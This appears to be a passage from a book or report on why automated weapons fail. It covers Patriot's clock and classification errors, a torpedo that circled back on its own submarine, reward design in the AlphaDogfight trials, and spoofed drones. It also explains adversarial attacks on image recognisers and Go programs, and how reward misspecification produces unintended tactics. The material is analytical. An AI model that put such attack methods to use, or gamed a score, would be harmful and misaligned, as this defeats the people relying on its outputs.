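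After Patriot's radar detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate where it should appear next. The system then processes signals only from that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object turns up inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud and tracks it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system does not find the object and has no target to fire at.

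The computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to convert the count into seconds using 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s

At 3,750 mph, the Scud speed given in GAO's text, a missile travels about 570 m in that time. GAO's table lists the shift as 687 m, which implies a faster missile.

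Patriot's designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, at speeds up to about 1,500 mph, and to move on after a few hours. After four hours, the same fault would have shifted the gate by about 9 m for a target at 1,500 mph. That was accurate enough for the original task, but the fault became dangerous when the Army changed the task. The battery at Dhahran had run 25 times as long and faced a target 2.5 times as fast.

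Two weeks before the attack, the Army had Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Patriot officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 percent. Since the shift grows steadily, it reaches that point after 20 hours and is five times as large after 100 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit from the data. They assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

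A correct clock might not have saved the barracks. The clock error explains why the battery didn't fire, but an interceptor can also miss. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute about how well Patriot worked in that war.

### A description that fitted a friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

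In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official British inquiry, describes how a nearby Patriot battery came to fire at it. The battery's computer compared the aircraft's flight path with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These criteria were very broad because they were based on the many different missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent, and the battery's crew saw a symbol on their display for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them.

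The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the aircrew didn't know about it. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it at the battery. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure in the aircraft would presumably have disabled both codes. Patriot's software treated the lack of an answer as one sign of a hostile missile, so the Tornado's fault reinforced the wrong classification.

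The crew had about one minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the air traffic. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

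The inquiry lists the battery's "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery operated without proper contact with its headquarters. The crew decided to launch.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had acted within procedures and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful to weapon designers, because transponders sometimes fail, and a rule that treats silence as evidence of hostility will eventually be applied to a friendly aircraft that cannot answer.

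The number of friendly aircraft made this more likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged by Patriot. It estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could lead to a shootdown.

Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, that gives about four false alarms and nine real ones, so almost a third of the alarms are false. If the software makes the mistake once in 1,000 flights, there are 41 false alarms, and 82 percent of alarms are false. A crew that trusts every alarm would then be wrong about most of them, even though the software classifies 99.9 percent of friendly flights correctly.

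The inquiry called for much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq. These would have helped, but they would also miss more missiles. Suppose the broad criteria catch 99 percent of attacking missiles and misclassify one friendly flight in 1,000, while the tight ones catch 90 percent and misclassify one in 10,000. Over 41,000 flights, the tight criteria avoid about 37 false alarms, but they let through nine more missiles out of every hundred. The enemy would have to fire about 410 missiles before the broad criteria caught one extra missile for each extra false alarm. The same code, with the same broad criteria, could therefore be reasonable in a war with huge missile attacks and a bad choice over Iraq in 2003.

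### When "ready" meant "fire"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any further launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this precaution led to the second shootdown. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led a study of the 2003 incidents for the Army Research Laboratory.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Batteries now stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not fire at it. Then electromagnetic interference created a false radar track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered his batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare to fire, but because the batteries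 were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

The interceptor flew towards the supposed missile and switched on its own seeker. There was no missile, but a US Navy F/A-18 was close by. The interceptor hit the jet and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who, according to The Register (2004), was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

The commanders had used the launcher's status as a substitute for permission to fire. But returning a launcher to ready removed the only barrier to an automatic launch, because nobody had to approve the target separately. The false track came from interference, so the main problem this time was the missing approval step rather than the target description.

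An operator can also abort a Patriot interceptor in flight. In this case, the operators believed that the interceptor was chasing an enemy missile. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to abort. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair and an obvious case of hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

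### The torpedo that came back

On 24 October 1944, by contrast, the crew of the American submarine USS Tang saw at once that their weapon had gone wrong but could not stop it.

The US Navy's war damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, relies on the accounts of the captain and the eight other survivors. Tang had crippled a Japanese transport in the Formosa Strait and had two torpedoes left. The crew spent about an hour rechecking them, partly withdrawing them from their tubes, inspecting the gyroscopes and seeing that the steering mechanism moved freely. The first torpedo ran straight at the transport. The second curved sharply left as soon as it cleared its tube and kept turning. The captain ordered emergency speed and tried to swing the submarine clear, but the torpedo struck near the stern about 20 seconds after launch.

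The torpedo had a safeguard against exploding close to the submarine. Water flowing past it turned a small impeller, which armed the warhead after the torpedo had travelled about 200 yards, or 12 seconds at its normal speed of 29 knots. Nothing in the report indicates that this device failed. The device measured how far the torpedo had travelled, but the crew's safety depended on how far the torpedo was from the submarine. These distances are nearly the same on a straight run but can differ when the torpedo turns.

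On a circular run, the distance a torpedo travels is very different from its distance from the submarine. At 29 knots, a torpedo travels about 326 yards in 20 seconds. If that path forms a full circle, the circle is 104 yards across. This is a rough estimate because the submarine was moving too, but it suggests that the torpedo armed without ever being 200 yards from Tang.

Circular runs were a known danger. Amusing Planet (2019), a popular history site, counts at least thirty by torpedoes from American submarines in the Second World War, including two that sank the submarines that fired them, USS Tullibee and USS Tang. The source is weak, and circular runs that hit nothing may have gone unrecorded.

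A better safeguard would also check direction, and would stop the motor or disarm the warhead if the torpedo turned much further than its ordered course required. The limit has to allow for intended turns, since torpedoes of that period could turn after launch to reach a set bearing. The check also needs its own sensor, because if a faulty gyroscope caused the turn, a check that read the same gyroscope could miss it. A spinning compass card and a simple switch might be enough, since the check only has to detect a large turn.

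The steering on Tang's torpedo certainly malfunctioned, so the sinking was partly a mechanical failure. The specification error was in the arming rule, which let a torpedo with broken steering endanger the submarine that fired it. The crew could make a malfunction less likely by inspecting the torpedo, but after launch only another condition built into it could limit the damage.

### A score that rewarded head-on attacks

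The designers of the Patriot software and the torpedo wrote the rules those weapons followed. In reinforcement learning, designers write only the score that a program is trained to maximize, so a difference between what they specified and what they wanted can stay hidden until somebody watches the trained program.

In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the program turned directly towards its opponent, fired its gun head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. It scored 213 kills against other programs and was destroyed 16 times.

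Training rules for human pilots normally forbid this. Pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart, to prevent accidents and because an aircraft that destroys another at close range may fly into the debris. They also may not make steep head-on gun attacks. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the simulation left out the safety bubble around each aircraft. Both the program and the human pilot regularly broke these limits.

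An example shows how a score can produce this style of flying. Suppose a head-on attack wins 80 percent of fights, loses 10 percent and ends in a collision in the other 10 percent. A slower approach wins 60 percent, loses 10 percent and ends without a result in 30 percent. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1 point. If the designers leave out a penalty for collisions, a collision scores zero. The head-on attack then averages 0.7 points and the slower one 0.5, so training favours the head-on attack. If the designers subtract 5 points for each collision, the head-on attack averages only 0.2. Training favours the slower approach whenever the penalty is more than 2 points.

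These figures are invented, and the public accounts of the trials don't give Heron's actual scoring. But the organisers knew about the general problem. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that a program learns slowly if it is scored only at the end of a fight, so developers often add smaller rewards during the fight for moves that experts consider good. It warns that such rewards tend to encourage unintended behaviour. For their own practice opponents, the organisers preferred to start with easy tasks and gradually make them harder.

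Whether the head-on attack was an error depends on what the program's owner wanted. The training limits don't apply in real combat, and an air force might gladly accept a collision between a cheap drone and an enemy fighter. But the attack would be a specification error if DARPA wanted a program to fly beside human pilots or to bring an expensive aircraft home. Nobody can therefore find the error by studying the program alone.

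The result also depended on a simplified simulation. It replaced the gun with a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, and an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside the cone. The program had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in combat, as the event's co-host told Aviation Today (2020). With real bullets and imperfect sensors, the same tactic might work much less well.

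No public account describes a fielded weapon that misbehaved because of a badly chosen training score. The closest recent case is the evader that stayed close to the walls in the 2026 interceptor experiment by Gavin and colleagues.

### What "well-programmed" can mean

Engineers distinguish between verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification describes what its users need. A weapon can pass the first check and fail the second. Patriot's classifier applied its criteria correctly to the Tornado, and the arming device on Tang's torpedo apparently worked as designed. A mathematical proof that the code was correct would not have fixed either specification.

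Even the clock error at Dhahran is hard to call simply a programming mistake, because the software would have met a specification that required accurate tracking for a few hours, but not one that required it for as long as the battery was switched on. GAO reports how long the designers expected the system to run, but that expectation is weaker than a written limit, which could have warned the crew. Later in 1992, GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* listed ill-defined and changing requirements as a recurring problem in American defence software.

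Tests can miss a wrong assumption if the testers share it. A tester who believes that batteries run for four hours will test the clock for four hours. A classifier with very broad criteria would look excellent if it were tested only on anti-radiation missiles, because every missile would fit the criteria. The testers would also have to include a descending friendly jet with a dead transponder to find the fault. GAO found that defence projects sometimes tested software against inaccurate models or never tested the whole system together.

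Copying a good design into a new setting can also create an error. Hawley recounts that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The design was reasonable for a nuclear war, in which people would accept enormous risks, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and a radar track is much easier to misread. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley and his colleagues concluded that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first instructions told crews not to use it. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

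Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992, so his account also vindicates him. But the Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's software, displays and largely automatic operation would have suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for the conditions of 2003.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group ARI, calls such brittleness a design problem rather than an operator problem, because a weapon's design largely determines how well people can supervise it in service. This is mostly right about the Tornado, since the Patriot crew had one minute and a display that showed a missile. But it understates the Army's responsibility. Better training, the missing IFF codes or a working link to headquarters might have saved the aircraft without any software change. In the F/A-18's case, commanders in the field created the dangerous combination of standby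 and automatic mode.

A well-programmed weapon needs more than correct code. Its owners also need a written list of the conditions that the specification assumes, such as running time, target speed and the number of friendly aircraft nearby, and someone must check the list whenever those conditions change. The list wouldn't catch an assumption that nobody had noticed, but at Dhahran one line stating the maximum running time could have been enough.

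### A fair comparison with human crews

People also shoot at the wrong targets. On 14 April 1994, US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people (GAO 1997). In 2003, the year of the two Patriot shootdowns, an American fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. It may therefore seem unfair to condemn a machine for making such mistakes.

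The reply is right that a weapon can be better than a person without being perfect, but these cases can't show which is better. Patriot's error rate in 2003, based on public figures, depends on the denominator. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one per 20,500, while Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements, which is 18 percent. A pilot flying home would care more about the first rate, and an officer deciding whether to approve a launch would care more about the second. No comparable figures exist for human crews facing the same traffic.

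A comparison of the Tornado and Black Hawk shootdowns should also cover all the people, software and procedures involved in each. Counting the first as a machine's error and the second as human error is misleading, because the Patriot crew chose to fire, relying on the computer's classification.

A fair trial would replay the same recorded radar tracks to two groups of crews, with the same time limits and the same proportion of dead transponders. One group would receive the computer's classification and the other only the raw data. The trial would have to count missed missiles as well as friendly aircraft shot down, because a crew could avoid hitting friendly aircraft by never firing. It would also have to include several kinds of attack. Hawley, who is sceptical about automation, accepts that people can't directly control every step against ballistic missiles and that a mass attack could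 overwhelm them.

Average error rates would still not show whether batteries tend to make errors together. Suppose 60 batteries each have a 1 percent chance of misjudging a certain unusual track. If their errors are independent, the expected number of batteries that misjudge it is 0.6, and ten or more are extremely unlikely to do so at once. If identical software causes the errors and every battery receives the same data, the expected number is still 0.6, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 60 misjudge the track together. Human crews with the same training may also make the same mistakes, so the difference between people and software is smaller than in this example. Shared software also has the advantage that one correction can fix every battery, if it arrives in time.

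After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. The restriction ended the shootdowns, and Patriot units did not fire again in the campaign. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission and that, luckily, no more arrived. The campaign therefore didn't show how many missiles would have got through under the restriction.

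## When the enemy changes what the weapon perceives

In 2003, Patriot shot down a Tornado whose transponder had failed and whose flight path happened to fit the criteria for a missile. An enemy may cause such mistakes deliberately, and error rates from ordinary tests are then a poor guide to what the weapon will do.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

Suppose engineers test a recogniser, the software that decides what an object in an image is, in 50 equally common conditions of light, weather and background. It is right 99.8 percent of the time in 49 of them and 60 percent of the time in one. Its average accuracy is

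(49 × 99.8 + 60) / 50 ≈ 99.0 percent.

In 1,000 encounters spread evenly over the 50 conditions, the recogniser makes about ten mistakes, eight of them in the 20 encounters under the bad condition. If an enemy can produce the bad condition every time, the recogniser makes 400 mistakes in 1,000 encounters. Making it perfect in the other 49 conditions would raise its average accuracy to 99.2 percent, but its accuracy against that enemy would still be 60 percent.

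Unlike bad weather, an enemy can look for conditions in which the weapon is less accurate and recreate them once they have worked. He can find them without understanding the software. If drones keep flying past trucks parked in a certain way, the drivers will notice and other units will copy them. The trick then works against every drone with the same software until somebody corrects the software. An enemy who creates such conditions in only a quarter of encounters still lowers accuracy to about 89 percent.

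Usually he just wants the weapon to miss his own vehicle. Where it goes instead is often nobody's plan.

### Chaff and the Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. An Exocet flies low over the sea towards an area the aircrew has chosen, then switches on its radar and homes in on a ship's echo. The frigate HMS Ambuscade fired chaff, a cloud of metal-coated fibres that reflects radar and gives the missile a false echo to follow.

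By most accounts, the chaff drew the missiles away from the frigate. They flew on, then detected and hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that the government had requisitioned to carry supplies. The ship had no chaff. Twelve men died, and the British land force lost three of its four heavy Chinook helicopters. This account is a reconstruction, because nobody could check what the missiles' radars had picked up.

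Argentina had no reason to regret the result, because the Atlantic Conveyor was a valuable military target. But a seeker that follows radar echoes would have had no way to avoid a hospital ship in the same place.

Chaff can still be well worth firing. Suppose ten missiles would all hit a warship without it. With chaff, two still hit the warship and eight turn away, of which two hit ships that nobody aimed at and six fall into the sea. The defenders have cut the total hits from ten to four, but half of the remaining hits are on other ships.

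The missile's designers could make it abort its attack once it loses its first target. That would protect the other ships, but any successful decoy would then end the attack, so a military that expects decoys has a reason not to design the missile this way.

### Drones that crossed the wrong border

A drone that loses its satellite fix to jamming can still hold its heading, but if nothing on board measures its movement over the ground, a 10 m/s crosswind carries it 36 km sideways in an hour. Spoofing makes the autopilot correct an error that doesn't exist. If the receiver puts the drone 20 km east of its true position, the autopilot steers it 20 km too far west. A person who spoofs a drone can therefore, in principle, choose which way it goes off course instead of leaving that largely to the wind.

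In 2026, Ukraine sent large numbers of long-range drones against Russian targets near the Gulf of Finland, including the oil ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga. Before the first drone strayed into Finland, the head of Finnish military intelligence, Pekka Turunen, warned that Russia was jamming GPS to counter such attacks and that drones could end up on Finnish territory, according to Daily Sabah's *Finland warns of rising risk of drones drifting from Ukraine war*.

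Finland has the best-established cases. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that three drones came down there at the end of March and a fourth in April. All four carried explosives, but only one exploded as it fell. According to Antena 3's *Finlanda confirmă că cele patru drone ucrainene căzute pe teritoriul său*, police and border guards examined the wreckage, analysed monitoring data and exchanged information with other countries, including Ukraine. The Straits Times' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* reports that they concluded in September that strong satellite-navigation jamming, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course. This finding does not support the idea that somebody steered the drones into Finland.

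The Estonian evidence is less settled. On 25 March, a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) quotes the head of Estonia's security service as confirming that the drone was Ukrainian. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that Estonian prosecutors closed the case in October because the explosion had destroyed too much of the drone for them to establish its origin or the exact circumstances. The two statements may reflect different standards of proof, since a security service can draw on radar tracks and intelligence, but they show how hard it is to prove why a single drone strayed.

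In Latvia, police confirmed that two drones had crashed into an oil depot at Rēzekne on 7 May (Dovhaniuk, in *Latvian police confirm two drones crashed into oil depot in Rezekne*). The crash damaged four empty tanks, and officials thought jamming might have disoriented the drones, according to The Media Line's *Drones That Hit Oil Facility in Latvia Likely Misdirected From Ukraine*. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, wrote on X that an investigation had proved Russia deliberately redirected them. A Ukrainian official alleged spoofing (Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Ukraine had a strong interest in blaming Russia. It is a party to the war, its drones had just damaged a friendly country's depot, and the affair brought down Latvia's defence minister and then its prime minister, as The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's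 strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) recounts.

Other official findings are more tentative. NATO fighters shot down a Ukrainian drone over Latvia on 14 August, and Latvia's armed forces said it had flown in from Belarus "most likely" under the influence of Russian electronic warfare (Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Balvu novadā notriektais drons bija Ukrainas bezpilota lidaparāts*). In March, another Ukrainian drone flew over Belarus before crashing in Lithuania.

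Romania has had two cases with unconfirmed causes. On 29 May, a Russian Geran-2 drone hit a block of flats in Galați and injured residents. The president said Ukrainian air defences had changed its course, but the acting defence minister told Digi24 he had no data to confirm this. If the president was right, the residents, like the crew of the Atlantic Conveyor, were hit by a weapon that other people's defences had diverted. In June, a naval drone blew up in the port of Constanța after the authorities had evacuated the area. Ukraine's navy said Russian electronic warfare had made it lose control of a drone nearby, but Romania had not yet established where the exploded one came from, according to Marica's *Constanța Port drone explosion*.

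In March, Military Times treated it as an open question whether Russia had steered any of these drones on purpose, and the later evidence leans towards an accident. To steer them reliably, Russian operators would have needed to know where each drone was and which way its route would turn next. ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) reports that, by Estonian defence minister Martin Herem's count, thousands of drones attacked Russian targets near Estonia, 39 entered Estonian airspace, mostly for a few minutes, and six came down there. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2 percent crossed the border. The count is incomplete because Estonian radars detect drones below 100 m only intermittently, and Russia may still have steered individual drones.

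Herem also named causes unrelated to electronic warfare, such as wrong settings before launch or damage from a near miss by Russian air defences. The stray flights continued into the autumn. On the night of 11 November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). One crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia, and Herem said nobody could give a substantiated explanation for its course.

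### Patterns that mislead image recognition

Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, describe a newer version of Russia's KUB loitering munition that steers by camera instead of GPS. Jamming satellite signals does little against such a drone, so the enemy has more reason to change what the camera sees.

A recogniser turns an image into numbers and adds up the evidence for each category. A toy version might have 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Random noise that shifts every pixel by 0.005 mostly cancels out and changes the total by about 0.005. An attacker who shifts every pixel by the same amount, but always in the damaging direction, changes the total by 0.5, a hundred times as much. Neural networks are more complicated than a single sum, but a similar effect helps explain why a change that a person can barely see can make them misread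 a picture. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that can make software miss or misidentify a real object when the patch is on or near it. A patch may fail in the field, where the pattern has to work through dirt, shadow, distance and changes of angle, and its designer seldom knows exactly which software the drone uses. Wilson and Donnelly write that a patch will hide a tank from a drone's software or make the tank look like a rock or a civilian vehicle, which is too strong as a general statement.

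A pattern that hides a vehicle also has to keep working as the drone approaches. Suppose it works in 90 percent of images, and the drone takes 20. If the images were independent, the vehicle would stay hidden in all 20 only 12 percent of the time. Hiding a vehicle is therefore harder when the software remembers objects it has already detected. But the same memory makes false objects more dangerous. If the software mistakes a harmless object for a tank in 10 percent of images, then on the same assumption it would do so at least once in 20 images 88 percent of the time. Successive images resemble each other, so taking more images has less effect than these figures suggest.

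The best field evidence comes from cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall they succeeded much less often than the academic literature had suggested. One likely reason is that the cars' software remembers signs it has already seen.

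Armies have tried cruder methods. In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. No public test shows whether the tyres prevented any attacks.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate misleading images and train the recogniser on them. It helps, but not nearly enough. Ordinary classifiers are right almost every time on a standard set of small pictures, but the best accuracy Brian Bartoldson and colleagues achieved in 2024 against small, deliberately chosen changes was about 74 percent. Military practice is further behind, and in August 2026 Sofia and colleagues still listed a baseline for adversarial testing as a task for 2026 and 2027, and an open benchmark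 for robustness as one for 2027 to 2029.

The recogniser's confidence is not a dependable warning either. ARI points out that trained software can give confident but wrong answers when conditions differ from its training data, and that neither operators nor current systems reliably notice in time. This difference is called distribution shift. ARI's example is software trained on overhead pictures of Houston and then used in Germany or Russia. An enemy can cause a distribution shift on purpose without using any mathematics.

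### Marines under a cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes such a case in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers in a DARPA programme spent six days training a detector to recognise people while US marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they put the detector in the middle of a traffic circle and asked eight marines to reach it without being detected.

All eight people evaded detection by the software. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and one stripped a fir tree and walked dressed in its branches. A human guard would have been suspicious of the giggling, but the software had been trained to recognise what people look like when they walk, and none of the eight looked like that.

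The detector was a prototype with six days of training, and engineers have since had years to improve such systems. They could also add pictures of marines under boxes to the training data, but the detector might still miss a marine inside a barrel. The test is good evidence that ordinary soldiers can find a weakness within a day without access to the code, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses a mature system has.

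### Losing to a bad player at Go

If weak software were the only problem, much stronger software should fix it. The board game Go can test this idea, because programs have beaten the best human players at it since 2016.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it easily. It won by leading KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe until it was too late to save. The method also worked against other strong programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, learned it and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

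KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

The comparison with war is imperfect because the attacking program could play against a fixed copy of KataGo as often as it needed, while an army can't run that many trials against an enemy drone in the field. A weapon's owner can also change the software before the enemy has finished studying it. But the army might capture a drone or buy the same commercial module, and then practise in simulation. A very simple opponent can also be enough to defeat a system, as in the experiment by Gavin and colleagues, where the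 pursuer caught agile drones but failed against one that merely hovered.

So a high success rate against strong, normal opponents is weak evidence about an opponent who plays for the machine's mistakes.

### Would several sensors solve it?

Engineers can respond by combining several kinds of sensor, which should make a weapon much harder to deceive. A pattern that fools a camera will not fool a radar, and a fake radar echo gives off no heat for an infrared sensor to detect. According to Wilson and Donnelly, modern systems combine camera, infrared, sound and radar data into one probability score and lock on to a target when the score passes a threshold.

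How much this helps depends on how the weapon combines its sensors. Suppose it has three, a decoy fools each one 10 percent of the time, each recognises a real target 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

| The weapon attacks if | Decoys attacked | Real targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| its only sensor reports a target | 10% | 95% |
| any one of three does | 27% | nearly 100% |
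| at least two of three do | 2.8% | 99% |
| all three do | 0.1% | 86% |

With the two-out-of-three rule, the weapon attacks fewer decoys and misses fewer real targets than it would with one sensor. The rule is probably enough to counter tyres, printed patterns and cardboard boxes.

But the calculation assumes that the sensors err independently, and an enemy can make them err together by building a decoy with the shape, heat and radar echo of a tank. If a fifth of the decoys fool all three sensors at once, the weapon with the two-out-of-three rule attacks about 22 percent of them instead of 2.8 percent. The enemy can also exploit the rule by blinding sensors. If the weapon attacks only when all three sensors agree, blinding any one of them protects a real tank. If the weapon ignores a blinded sensor and relies on the others, the enemy can blind the sensor that the decoy can't fool.

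Navigation has a similar limit. A drone can compare its satellite position with its inertial estimate and reject a sudden jump of 20 km. But the inertial estimate drifts, so the comparison has to allow a margin of error, and it can't detect false positions within that margin.

Extra sensors also add expense and weight. An expensive cruise missile can carry several, but the small attack drones in Ukraine use guidance modules that cost about $70. Combining sensors makes deception harder and more expensive, but the remaining errors still aren't random, so the enemy can look for the worst ones.

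### When two automatic responses feed each other

Sometimes a weapon is deceived without anyone intending it. Two opposing machines can each respond correctly to what the other has just done, yet together produce an outcome neither side wanted.

In a harmless case from 2011, two Amazon booksellers let software set their prices for a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. As their owners had specified, one program always set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second always set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each full round raised the prices by about 27 percent, and the biologist Michael Eisen watched the more expensive copy climb past $23 million before somebody stepped in.

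Suppose two armies have automatic defences along a border, and each answers every launch by the other with 1.2 launches on average. A full round multiplies the launches by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so one false radar track leads to about 38 launches after ten rounds. An outsider who wanted a fight could supply that track. If each side answers with only 0.8 launches, the factor is 0.64 and the exchange dies out. Each army can test its own rule and still not know whether an exchange would grow or die out, because that depends on the product of the two rules and the enemy keeps its rule secret.

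No known war has started like this. Real exchanges are slower and usually involve people at some point. Events around the Gulf of Finland followed a similar but milder pattern. A Ukrainian strike led to Russian jamming, which apparently sent drones into NATO countries, and on 19 May a Romanian fighter shot one down over Estonia (Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026)). The escalation stopped there, partly because Ukraine apologised and Estonia accepted that it was not the target.

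People also deliberately held fire in some cases. When two Ukrainian drones entered Finnish airspace in May, the Finnish Air Force sent fighters and helicopters after them but decided not to shoot because the drones were so close to the Russian border. According to Herem, Estonia and Russia also avoid firing towards each other. He says this restraint makes drones near the border very difficult to destroy, so some get through.

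## How much reliability can be shown before use

Suppose a drone flies 100 test missions and never attacks a wrong target. If its true failure rate were 3 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of this record, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The tests therefore make a rate above 3 percent unlikely, but they can't distinguish 2 percent from zero.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 5 percent. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 faultless trials, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 4,700 trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

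In the Patriot example, the difference between these two rates determined whether a third or four fifths of the alarms were false. But few armies can afford so many trials of a weapon that destroys itself. Reuters puts the price of a Ukrainian naval drone at close to $250,000, so 3,000 complete attacks would use up about $750 million worth of drones.

### When the trials don't match the war

The rule of three assumes independent trials under the conditions of actual use, but testers often fly many missions on the same day at the same range. In the extreme case where the day's weather alone decides whether a fault appears, 3,000 flights on 30 days count as 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 10 percent.

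A software update can also make earlier test results irrelevant. Sofia and colleagues expect defence software to change weekly and AI models daily. Flying 3,000 new trials for each weekly version would mean about 430 flights a day. Sofia and colleagues propose incremental certification, in which engineers re-examine only the evidence that a change affects. This should work for a new radio module with a clearly defined interface. It is harder to apply to a retrained recogniser, because retraining can change how a neural network classifies any image, including images it used to classify correctly.

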